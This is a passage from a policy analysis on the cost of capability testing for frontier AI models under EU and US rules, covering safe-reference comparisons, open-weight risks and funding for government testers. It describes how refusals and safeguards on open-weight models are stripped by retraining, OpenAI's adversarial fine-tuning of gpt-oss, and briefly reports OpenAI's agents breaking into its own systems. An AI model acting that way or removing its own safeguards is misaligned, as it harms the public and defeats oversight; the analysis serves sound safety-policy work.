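Testing one model costs $3.9 million in the middle case, which is about 0.08% of revenue for a developer that earns $5 billion a year and nearly 8% for one that earns $50 million. Many small developers will never have to pay this because the rules don't cover their models. The cost is a problem mainly for small firms whose models are capable enough to be covered.

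### Which small developers do the rules cover?

The EU's presumption of systemic risk depends on training computation, not company size. The Code's chairs assumed there would be 5 to 15 providers, but in the Future of Life Institute's copy of their statement, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ training operations within a few years. One company can release many models, but even at ten per company, 300 models would mean 30 providers, twice the top of the chairs' range.

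The chairs urged the Commission to prevent this by raising the threshold, giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption, or taking capability into account. Each would help firms of any size whose models lag behind the frontier. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the amendment left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged.

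Three US states use a revenue threshold. Illinois's SB 315 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California and New York have the same two thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York originally defined a large developer by computing power but switched to revenue to match California, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. New York will start enforcing its law in January 2027.

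A frontier developer below the revenue line has few duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded enactment, requires it to publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. The Act also bars it from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. None of these duties requires a capability test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a similar split in New York.

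Large developers must also publish a framework that sets capability thresholds and explains how they assess them. In Illinois, they must pay for an annual outside audit from 2028, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first such requirement in the US. The audit covers compliance with the law, but the law doesn't specify how hard a developer must work to draw out a model's abilities. The revenue exemption therefore frees small firms from a duty that is already lighter than the EU's.

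Revenue is also a poor measure of who can afford testing. The Future Society's 2023 figures imply an investment of about €2 billion for a model at 10²⁶ operations. A company that can raise close to that much can pay $3.9 million for tests, even if it has sold nothing yet. The states count the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. If training becomes cheap enough for truly small firms to pass 10²⁶, the exemption will protect the firms it seems designed for, but it will also leave a much larger number of capable models untested.

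### What relief does the Code give?

The Code relaxes some requirements for small and medium-sized enterprises and for "small mid-caps", the next size up, mostly by reducing paperwork. These firms may send less detailed reports to the AI Office and may assign oversight to one board member instead of a committee. The $3.9 million estimate doesn't include documentation, so these savings don't reduce it. Even a ten-person company must still be able to elicit its model's capabilities as well as the misusers in its risk scenarios could.

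Small firms may ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, and the Office "may provide support or resources", but it has few staff to spare. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the Office's AI safety unit. If ten small firms each borrowed the middle case's team of five for three months, they would use 12.5 person-years, about a third of the evaluation unit's annual capacity.

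Developers must also give outside evaluators free access to their models after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The tokens for one large hacking test could be worth up to $200,000.

Before release, a firm of any size can use the Appendix 3.5 exception if it can't find a qualified outside evaluator. The firm must search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The exception would save it $1 million in the middle case. But the exception has no provision about price, so a firm that finds a qualified evaluator and can't afford the fee shouldn't rely on it.

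A company that uses the exception must explain its use to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk decision. Suppose the capability threshold is 60, the company's own testers get a score of 45, and it adds 10 points for abilities they may have missed. The total of 55 is below the threshold. If the lack of an outside check justifies another 8 points, the total is 63, and the company has to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and pay for safeguards, although it saved $1 million on testing.

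### Clearing a model by comparison

Appendix 2 offers a cheaper route for a model that is no more dangerous than an existing one, called a safe reference model. Either a full assessment must have found the reference model's risks acceptable, or the model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must also have enough information about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. A developer is assumed to have this information about its own models, and about any model for which it has everything a full assessment would need, including the parameters.

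The new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it creates no materially different risk scenario and scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of both general ability and abilities specific to the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference between the models that would make the new one materially riskier. The Code allows for negligible measurement error and small gains that don't materially raise the risk. If the developer's information or measurements are uncertain, it must add "a sufficiently wide safety margin". This margin is a kind of buffer, measured from the reference model's score instead of from a capability threshold.

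Suppose a small company fully assessed model A last year and now wants to release a cheaper model, B. On a benchmark of 300 virology questions, A gets 50% right and B gets 40%. If sampling error were the only uncertainty, the margin for 95% one-sided confidence would be

m = 1.645 × √{[a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ n},

where a and b are the two scores and n is the number of questions. Here m is 6.6 percentage points, so B's ten-point deficit is enough. If B had scored 45%, the deficit would be smaller than the margin, and the company would need about 540 questions to be equally confident. The formula treats the two scores as independent, which usually overstates the error when both models answer the same questions. A real margin would also have to cover weak elicitation and gaps in what the benchmark measures.

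The comparison itself would cost about $41,000, or about 1% of the middle-case bill. Running three such benchmarks on both models, with ten attempts per question and 16,000 tokens per attempt, would use 288 million tokens, which would cost about $1,150 at $4 per million. The other $40,000 would pay for a month of one person's time.

It is less clear how much testing the comparison replaces. For the risk in question, the comparison removes the duties to arrange outside evaluation before release and to give evaluators free access afterwards. But the Code doesn't expressly waive internal testing, and the benchmarks must follow Measure 3.2, which applies the elicitation standard in Appendix 3. A company could argue that further tests would be disproportionate to the risk, since the recitals call for proportionate scrutiny, but it would be wise to ask the AI Office before relying on that argument.

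The route fails if B has a new capability that the benchmarks miss. If the company trained B to work with tools for days at a time, for example, B could score below A on every short test and still be better at hacking. Because the company knows about this difference, it can't clear B for cyber risk on the benchmark scores alone. It may still be able to clear B for biological risk, since the Code applies the comparison to each risk separately.

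A newcomer's more basic problem is that it has no model A. It usually can't use a competitor's closed model as the reference because it can't inspect the parameters or the full test results. A downloadable model provides the parameters, but perhaps not enough information about its training and safeguards. The cheapest route in the Code therefore mostly helps companies that have already assessed a model or had one on the market before July 2025. A large developer can test its flagship once and clear several smaller models by comparing them with it, while a start-up has to pay for a full assessment of its first model.

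The saving may also be temporary. If model A stops qualifying as a safe reference, perhaps because a better test reveals a dangerous ability, the company has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped for B.

### Do fixed costs entrench large firms?

Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, argues in *EU AI Act* (2025), its comments on the Code's third draft, that the testing duties would exclude smaller developers. It rejects the premise that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected, because small teams increasingly reach state-of-the-art performance by building on open models. It also objects that the draft mostly scales duties to the risk, not to the developer's size.

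Cost is only part of Hugging Face's objection. It accepts that developers can measure cyber risk, and says that in its experience collaboration can make the cost manageable. But it says there is no scientific consensus on how to test for risks from biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It argues that large companies can produce results loosely related to these risks, while smaller and open developers depend on shared scientific methods that don't exist yet.

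This argument has lost some force since March 2025. Hugging Face cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from the language models of the time, but by 2026 a model had outscored every expert who took the Virology Capabilities Test. Hugging Face also described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into its own systems. The objection about methods still has merit for biology, because the largest laboratory trial couldn't establish whether AI helped or hindered novices.

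Larger companies have also objected to the cost of outside testing. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that giving evaluators engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access goes far beyond existing practice. It proposes relying more on outside research after release and on bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Both are much cheaper for developers, but they come too late to show whether a model needs safeguards before release. The final Code kept the duties to provide access and computing.

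Small developers should arguably be treated the same way because someone who wants to misuse a model will choose whichever is most helpful and has the weakest safeguards. If one capable model goes untested because its developer is small, the safeguards on other models protect the public less. The Illinois General Assembly has considered a separate bill with a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

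Both sides have a point, but about different firms. For a company that trains a model from scratch at 10²⁵ operations, testing is a small fraction of the investment, so the cost of training is a much bigger barrier to entry. The entrenchment argument is stronger for a company that reaches similar performance cheaply. Required testing can also entrench large developers by delaying newcomers, who have to compete for a few specialist evaluators who already work with the largest developers.

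The danger from an untested model depends on what else is available. A model that is weaker in every relevant way than one already free to download gives a misuser little extra help. For this reason, the Code exempts such models from its duties to guard against theft. A small firm with a model at the frontier can't make the same argument, so its model needs a full test and the firm has to find a way to pay for it.

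### Sharing the bill

Firms that only adapt someone else's model have the best case for paying less. New York's definition of a frontier developer, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), refers to the computing power the person has used or intends to use, so a company that uses little computing power to adapt a large model seems to fall outside it.

A supplier's tests can also cover much of the risk from an adapted model. Suppose the supplier spent $1 million on malicious fine-tuning and could raise the model's score only to 52, against a threshold of 60. A customer that spends $20,000 retraining the model for legal work is unlikely to raise it higher. But if the supplier tested only with prompts, its results would be weak evidence about a version that a customer retrains on chemistry data. That customer might test only what it changed, which would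 cost about $150,000 using the low case's figures for staff and inference. It would also need the supplier's detailed results, which go to the AI Office under the Code. The public gets at most an edited summary, so the customer would have to negotiate access in its contract.

Shared test suites would help firms that train their own models. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that evaluations should be affordable and standardised enough for a developer to use the same results in several countries. He points to the international network of government institutes and to AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers twelve categories of hazard. But AILuminate tests how safely a model responds, so it can't replace worst-case capability testing.

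If ten firms shared the middle case's question set, cyber range and secure environment, each would pay $133,000 a year instead of $1.33 million. The total for one model would fall from $3.9 million to about $2.7 million. Most of that would pay for outside evaluators and the developer's own testers, whose work the firms can't simply reuse from one model to the next.

Developers could also save money by sharing testers. The middle case assumes that a developer can hire five people for exactly three months, at a cost of $600,000. But specialists may want permanent jobs, and keeping all five for a year would cost $2.4 million. Four firms with one model each could share the team and keep it busy if they staggered their releases. If the team depended on the firms financially, it couldn't also serve as their outside evaluator under the Code. Illinois also bars auditors from having a financial interest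 in the developer.

Subsidies could cover the rest, but free computing alone would help little. The Illinois General Assembly's proposed *AI Safety Measures Act* would create a public cloud computing service called ILCompute. Inference and fine-tuning make up only about 12% of the middle-case cost, so a small developer would gain more from grants to hire evaluators.

Large developers could fund those grants. New York already plans to charge them for the administrative costs of its law, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, and a similar levy could pay for testing. Ten small firms with shared tests would need about $27 million a year to test one model each. If ten large developers split this, each would pay about what it costs to test one more model of its own. They would probably resist paying for their competitors' tests. Free testing might also encourage small firms to order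 tests they don't need, so a grant might cover 80% of the bill and leave the firm to pay about $540,000.

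## Can developers who release model weights meet the standard?

Releasing a model's weights doesn't exempt a developer from the EU's testing duties. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code covers openly licensed models with systemic risk. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The duties are harder to meet for these models because testers must at least match the misusers in each risk scenario, and a misuser who has the weights can retrain the model. A credible test therefore has to include malicious fine-tuning.

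### Why release raises the bar

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the model but has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

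Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards. Switching off a filter that runs alongside the model is trivial, and removing the model's refusals takes only a little more work. Casper and colleagues report that the best protections have withstood only several hundred steps of retraining when outsiders attacked them. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Tse and colleagues add that only one capable group has to do this, since it can then share the altered model with people who lack the skill. Testers therefore can't ignore retraining just because a typical misuser wouldn't know how to do it.

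Attackers can also use methods that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 50% higher than GLM-5.2 on the company's own coding test, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Both versions use the same base model, and Z.ai credited the improvement to post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of data. An outsider with fewer resources might gain less, but the result suggests that later training can make an existing model much more capable.

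When a better method appears, the developer of a closed model can repeat its tests and tighten its safeguards, while the developer of an open-weight model can warn the AI Office but can't change the copies already in use. Before release, the open-weight developer would have to anticipate years of progress in its tests, which it can't fully do however much effort it makes. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of capability, which has the same effect as a wider buffer.

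### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 after trying to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker with technical skill, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Such an attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do substantial further training on it.

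OpenAI acted as the attacker, using the same system that trains its own reasoning models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The first round of training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving the model's general ability. The researchers then trained one version for biology, using specialist data and a web browser, and another for hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

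They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The o3 comparison mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. In biology, a model crosses that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
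|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
| SecureBio's four biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
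| Professional-level hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

The SecureBio tests were an outside check, though OpenAI and SecureBio ran them together. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so its comparison doesn't include them.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model never refused the hacking tasks and the retrained one didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological risk but wouldn't substantially advance what models could do, and this contributed to its decision to release the weights.

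### What the study could have missed

Wallace and colleagues retrained their own model but not its rivals, which distorts the comparison. If model 1 is the new model and model 2 is the rival, the measured difference is

S₁ − S₂ = (S*₁ − S*₂) − (G₁ − G₂),

where S is the measured score, S* is the best achievable score and G is the elicitation gap. The measured difference is accurate only if the two gaps are equal. Suppose the new model scores 50 after retraining and could reach 52, while an untuned rival scores 46 and could reach 54. The new model looks four points more capable but is really two points less capable. The study therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to existing risks. It also understates how dangerous the models already available for download could be.

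The researchers also had the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer, but this didn't raise its score on the multiple-choice test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, the only biology test for which they report results. For hacking, none of the extra techniques added more than four percentage points. These results are some evidence that the elicitation gap was small. But the researchers used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets, and they didn't give the model the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

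A persistent attacker could still get further on the hacking challenges. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for attempts that tend to fail together. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. At the $10 or so that AISI paid for an average hacking attempt with other models, this would cost about $3,700 per challenge. So many attempts might deter someone attacking a live system, where each failure risks detection, but not someone searching downloaded code for flaws.

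### Computing and expertise

Wallace and colleagues don't report what their study cost, but they assumed an attacker could spend seven figures on computing. Matching that attacker could cost anywhere from $1 million to almost $10 million. The middle-case budget of $3.9 million includes only $50,000 for fine-tuning. Raising that amount to $1 million would bring the total to about $4.8 million, and raising it to $10 million would bring the total to about $13.8 million.

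Repeating the study would take more than money for computing. OpenAI already had a training system, staff who knew how to use it, and biology data it had developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. For the troubleshooting test, experts with PhDs wrote up procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't available online, and 12 independent experts supplied a human baseline. Even OpenAI says it didn't have the capacity to retrain every model in the comparison.

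Companies that train their own reasoning models, such as DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba, probably have the engineering skills to do something similar. They may lack the biological data and the specialists to prepare it. Five specialists working for three months at the staff rate used for the middle case would cost $600,000, if the developer could find them. A company that only adapts other people's models may lack the training system too. Some independent evaluators know biology well but may never have trained a large model.

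OpenAI withheld the retrained models and the details of its method, which could have helped attackers. Other developers therefore have to redo much of the work, unless a trusted tester keeps the data and retrains models for several developers.

Developers could run a cheaper test by removing the model's refusals and giving it tools, but skipping the specialist training. In OpenAI's study, this would have captured most of the improvement in biology. Any competent open-weight developer can probably afford it, but it could miss abilities that appear only after specialist training.

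### What other developers have reported

Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded model families of 2025. Only gpt-oss came with tampering tests, in which the tester alters the model before measuring what it can do. The reports for DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 included none, though the developers may have run tests without reporting them. The Future of Life Institute found no reports that any of the elicitation methods in the EU's Code had been used on DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Max or Meta's Llama 4.

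Neither comparison covers Moonshot, Xiaomi or Mistral. OpenAI's study provides some public evidence about Moonshot's Kimi K2, but it tested the model only for comparison, without fine-tuning it. Mistral has signed the Code, so it must report to the AI Office on any model with systemic risk, but the public may see only an edited summary.

In its 2025 preparedness report on Code World Model, Meta left out malicious fine-tuning, and so didn't retrain the model, because it assumed that a misuser wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. This argument is weak if an expert can retrain the model once and share the result. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from its Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under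 preparedness.

The contrast between the novice attacker Meta assumed and the well-funded expert OpenAI assumed supports Zhang's (2026) proposal in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers describe the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins. Zhang found that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague or unstated. With these descriptions, a regulator could see whether testing cost little because it was efficient or because the developer assumed a weak attacker.

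Z.ai's record improved in 2026. It had trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities, and on 14 August it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security partners tested the model in the meantime and that Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said this was, to his knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety reasons for delaying a release of weights (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Two weeks is ten working days, half the Code's usual minimum, though Z.ai may have started testing earlier. The framework it later wrote with Concordia AI calls tests with adversarial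 fine-tuning "a necessary step", but its account of the GLM-5.3 release doesn't mention any such tests.

Thinking Machines, a US company, retrained its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests. Its post, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, says these versions provided no new help with weapons or hacking tasks compared with existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, and one of them, FAR.AI, covered weapons and hacking. This shows that a developer other than OpenAI can do such work, but the post gives no scores and doesn't describe specialist training in biology or hacking. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he expected from a US laboratory.

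### Worst case, added risk or testing after release

Casper and colleagues consider tampering tests necessary to assess the real risks of open-weight models. The main argument for requiring these tests before release is that a missed danger becomes permanent. But nobody can test every way of altering a model, and an expensive requirement could discourage releases that help researchers and defenders. Tse and colleagues would scale the testing to the model's capability. A model more capable than the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below the frontier would get a simplified evaluation.

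Another approach is to judge only the risk that a release adds beyond what is already available. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement on assessing openness this way, and Thinking Machines used it to justify releasing Inkling. If people can already download a more dangerous model, withholding a less dangerous one protects nobody. This approach can also be cheap, because a developer may only need to compare its model with an existing one.

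The result depends heavily on the baseline, and Zhang warns that a shared one is often difficult to establish. An open model could add considerable risk even if it only matches a closed model's score, because the closed model's developer can monitor users and block accounts.

Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose the capability threshold is 60, the best downloadable model scores 45, and every new release scores three points more than the last. The fifth release reaches the threshold, although no single release added much. Wallace and colleagues raise this concern and say developers should consider absolute risk as well. A regulator could limit the problem by measuring each release against a fixed baseline, so that the permitted level doesn't rise with every new model.

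Outside researchers and government institutes could take on some of the cost by testing models after release. They could retrain the weights without the developer's permission, using the same tools as an attacker. Their findings could warn defenders and improve decisions about the next model. But if they found a serious danger, nobody could recall the weights, so these tests can't replace a developer's own tests before release.

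A staged release can allow some of that outside work to happen earlier. Thinking Machines describes an intermediate stage in which outsiders retrain a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can still monitor them and revoke access. This seems especially useful for evaluators who have biological expertise but no training system. The developer would pay for computing and supervision, and would need to let the evaluators attempt harmful training that it normally blocks.

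### Can tests of closed models stand in?

The best open models lag behind the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, according to estimates that Casper and colleagues cite. An open-weight developer might therefore hope to rely on tests that a closed developer has already run on a model of similar ability.

The timing would suit slow and expensive tests. The laboratory trial with 153 novices ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. If open models lag closed ones by 6 to 12 months, they would have matched the closed models in that trial between February and August 2026, so the results arrived at about the time they became relevant to open models. But the trial didn't test models that an expert had retrained for biology, so it couldn't establish the worst case.

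An average lag can also hide large differences between fields. On SecureBio's tests, the retrained gpt-oss roughly matched o3 less than four months after o3's release. Rankings among closed models also vary by field. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* compares several on three of the same SecureBio tests. Of the models with reported scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest in molecular biology (48.0) and virology (46.9) but highest on knowledge of human pathogens (64.3). An open model that matches a closed one overall could therefore be ahead of it in the area that matters most. The developer would at least have to run cheap tests in each area to find out.

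Under the Code, a developer usually can't use a rival's closed model as a safe reference model. Closed models are also becoming less useful as evidence of safety because their developers increasingly treat them as dangerous. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High biological capability in July 2025, and Anthropic took a similar precaution with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The estimated lag of 6 to 12 months suggests that open models would match ChatGPT Agent between January and July 2026, and Mythos 5.1 between March and September 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic could respond by adding safeguards on their own servers, but an open-weight developer can't rely on such safeguards once it has released the weights. It would have to show through its own tests that its model is less dangerous, or withhold it.

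## Can government testers do the work instead?

A government institute could build one set of tests and use it on every developer's models, including those of firms that can't afford to build their own tests. The main candidates are AISI in the UK, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US and the EU's AI Office. AISI and CAISI need the developer's agreement to test a closed model before release, though they can test open-weight models without it. The AI Office can demand access to models but has few staff to test them.

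AISI has the most money. Mint puts AISI's budget at about £66 million a year and says the British government gave it £240 million in 2025. Congress's agreement for fiscal 2026, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives CAISI "up to $10,000,000". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The US government recently added "Super Intelligence" to the centre's name, making it CAISSI, but most figures are published under the older name.

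| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | About £66 million | $10 million, plus $5 million from the loan | About $13 million for 36 staff (illustrative) |
| Staff | Roughly 100 | Probably about 30 | 36 in the evaluation unit |
| Access to closed models | By agreement | By agreement | By legal demand |
| Power to penalise | None | None | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |

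The estimate of CAISI's staff is based on Transformer's statement that AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI. The AI Office's budget is also an estimate. It is the unit's headcount in July 2026 multiplied by $350,000, the cost of a US government specialist in the estimate below.

### What would a fully funded CAISI cost?

In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing figures with those of similar bodies. A limited CAISI would cost $26 million a year and run core tests for risks such as weapons and hacking. A full version would cost $84 million and test more models more often, work closely with intelligence agencies and help to shape international standards.

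IFP multiplies a government salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to get an all-in cost of about $350,000 per specialist. The full version costs $52 million, enough for about 149 people. Of that, $24.6 million is for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field, $10.2 million for distributing the findings and working with industry, and $3.5 million for bringing in frontier expertise.

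IFP then adds support staff and 10% for other overheads. If B is the cost of all staff plus those overheads, contracts add 10% of B and computing adds 8%:

Total = B × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 1.18B.

If the total is $84 million, B is about $71 million, which would pay for roughly 185 people and leave $5.7 million a year for computing. The same calculation for the limited version gives about 57 people and $1.8 million for computing. But with IFP's assumption of one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, the published parts add up to only $74 million to $79 million, slightly short of the full estimate.

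The computing share looks large enough for current hacking tests. At $4 per million tokens, testing both the helpful-only and final versions of a model costs up to $400,000 in the middle case. At that cost, $5.7 million would cover 14 models a year and $1.8 million would cover four. Either amount could cover many more if the average attempt cost $10, as it did in AISI's token experiments.

The share is too small for more demanding work. A thousand attempts at week-long tasks would cost up to $4 million, or 70% of the full version's computing budget. Matching the attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study would take at least $1 million in computing per open-weight model, so the full version could do this for five models at most, with little left for anything else. Free tokens from developers would help with closed models, but the developers would then decide how many tokens the government could use.

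AISI's budget also suggests that 8% is low. If AISI has about 100 employees, its budget is about £660,000 per employee, or $860,000 at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. IFP's full version would have about $450,000 per person. Computing probably accounts for some of the difference, although AISI also pays for research grants and other outside work.

IFP may have underestimated staff costs too. It assumes that tests can go many years without major updates, so CAISI could move engineers from building tests to running them. But a model solved AISI's Zero Energy range the first time the range was used. If CAISI has to replace its hardest tests every year, it can't move many of those engineers.

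On the other hand, IFP's total covers much more than dangerous-capability testing, including work on standards and tracking how other countries use AI. IFP also calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the US spent the same fraction of its government budget as the UK does. This comparison exaggerates the need, because the cost of testing depends on the number of models and the difficulty of the tests, not on the size of the government's budget.

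### What Congress has done

Congress has not yet provided even the limited funding proposed for CAISI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to write CAISI into law. As drafted, H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to supply the money in a separate bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that this amount would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, a little better.

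The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need about $100 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* says he offered an amendment for that amount, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources say instead that a House rule capped the bill at $20 million and stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them.

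The president's 2027 budget request would increase CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by officials of CAISI's parent agency. (IFP gives the request as $27 million.) But the same request would cut the agency's laboratory funding from $844 million to $729 million, and the House's draft would cut it slightly further. IFP suggests that the agency could move money from its laboratories to CAISI without waiting for Congress. Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million this way would take about 8% of the 2026 laboratory budget from other programmes while their funding was shrinking.

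An increase in CAISI's funding may have to wait until next year. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, though Obernolte hoped for a combined vote in December. The House had passed three of its 12 spending bills for 2027 by late October, and Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) doesn't list the one that funds CAISI among them. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December. On 20 November, Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described negotiations over what follows it as deadlocked, with one senior Democrat pushing for another stopgap into early 2027. Democrats will control both chambers by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

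### Staff, time and access

A larger budget would not necessarily attract the right people. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more at companies, FedScoop reports. He wants to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". The salary in IFP's estimate is less than half of the €425,000 that The Future Society assumed for a San Francisco red-teamer in 2023. IFP says CAISI would have to use special hiring authorities to pay senior researchers more than the normal government maximum. Short tours may attract people who wouldn't accept a permanent pay cut, but CAISI would lose much of their experience when they left.

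Testers also need enough time before a model's release. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and that they often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Suppose the connection allows a million tokens a minute. In five days a tester could use 7.2 billion tokens, enough for 144 hacking attempts of 50 million tokens each, compared with 1,000 in the middle case. If three testers share the connection equally, each can make only 48 attempts, and a bigger computing budget wouldn't raise that number.

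Those accounts come from private evaluators, and governments may get better terms. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and developers often gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). But a government that depends on agreements still has to keep the companies willing to cooperate. Private evaluators also have to stay on good terms with developers, and Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that this is their underlying problem. He thinks it leads to short testing periods and limited access.

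Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should happen during training, because a model that acts against its developer could cause harm before its release. Earlier access would also give misuse testers more time. They would still have to test the finished model, since later training can add abilities.

### What only a state has

Governments hold the classified knowledge that some weapons tests need, and they run laboratories where specialists already have clearances and secure computers. Edwards reports that CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments and that the TRAINS Taskforce brings in specialists from other agencies. AISI works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The AI Office is in a weaker position because the relevant secrets mostly belong to the EU's member states, which would have to share them.

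States can also pass laws that compel access. In the US, an executive order of 2 June asks agencies to set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill introduced on 10 November that would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, access to the most powerful models before first releasing them and before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could extend it by another 30. The bill's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, says outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace such reviews.

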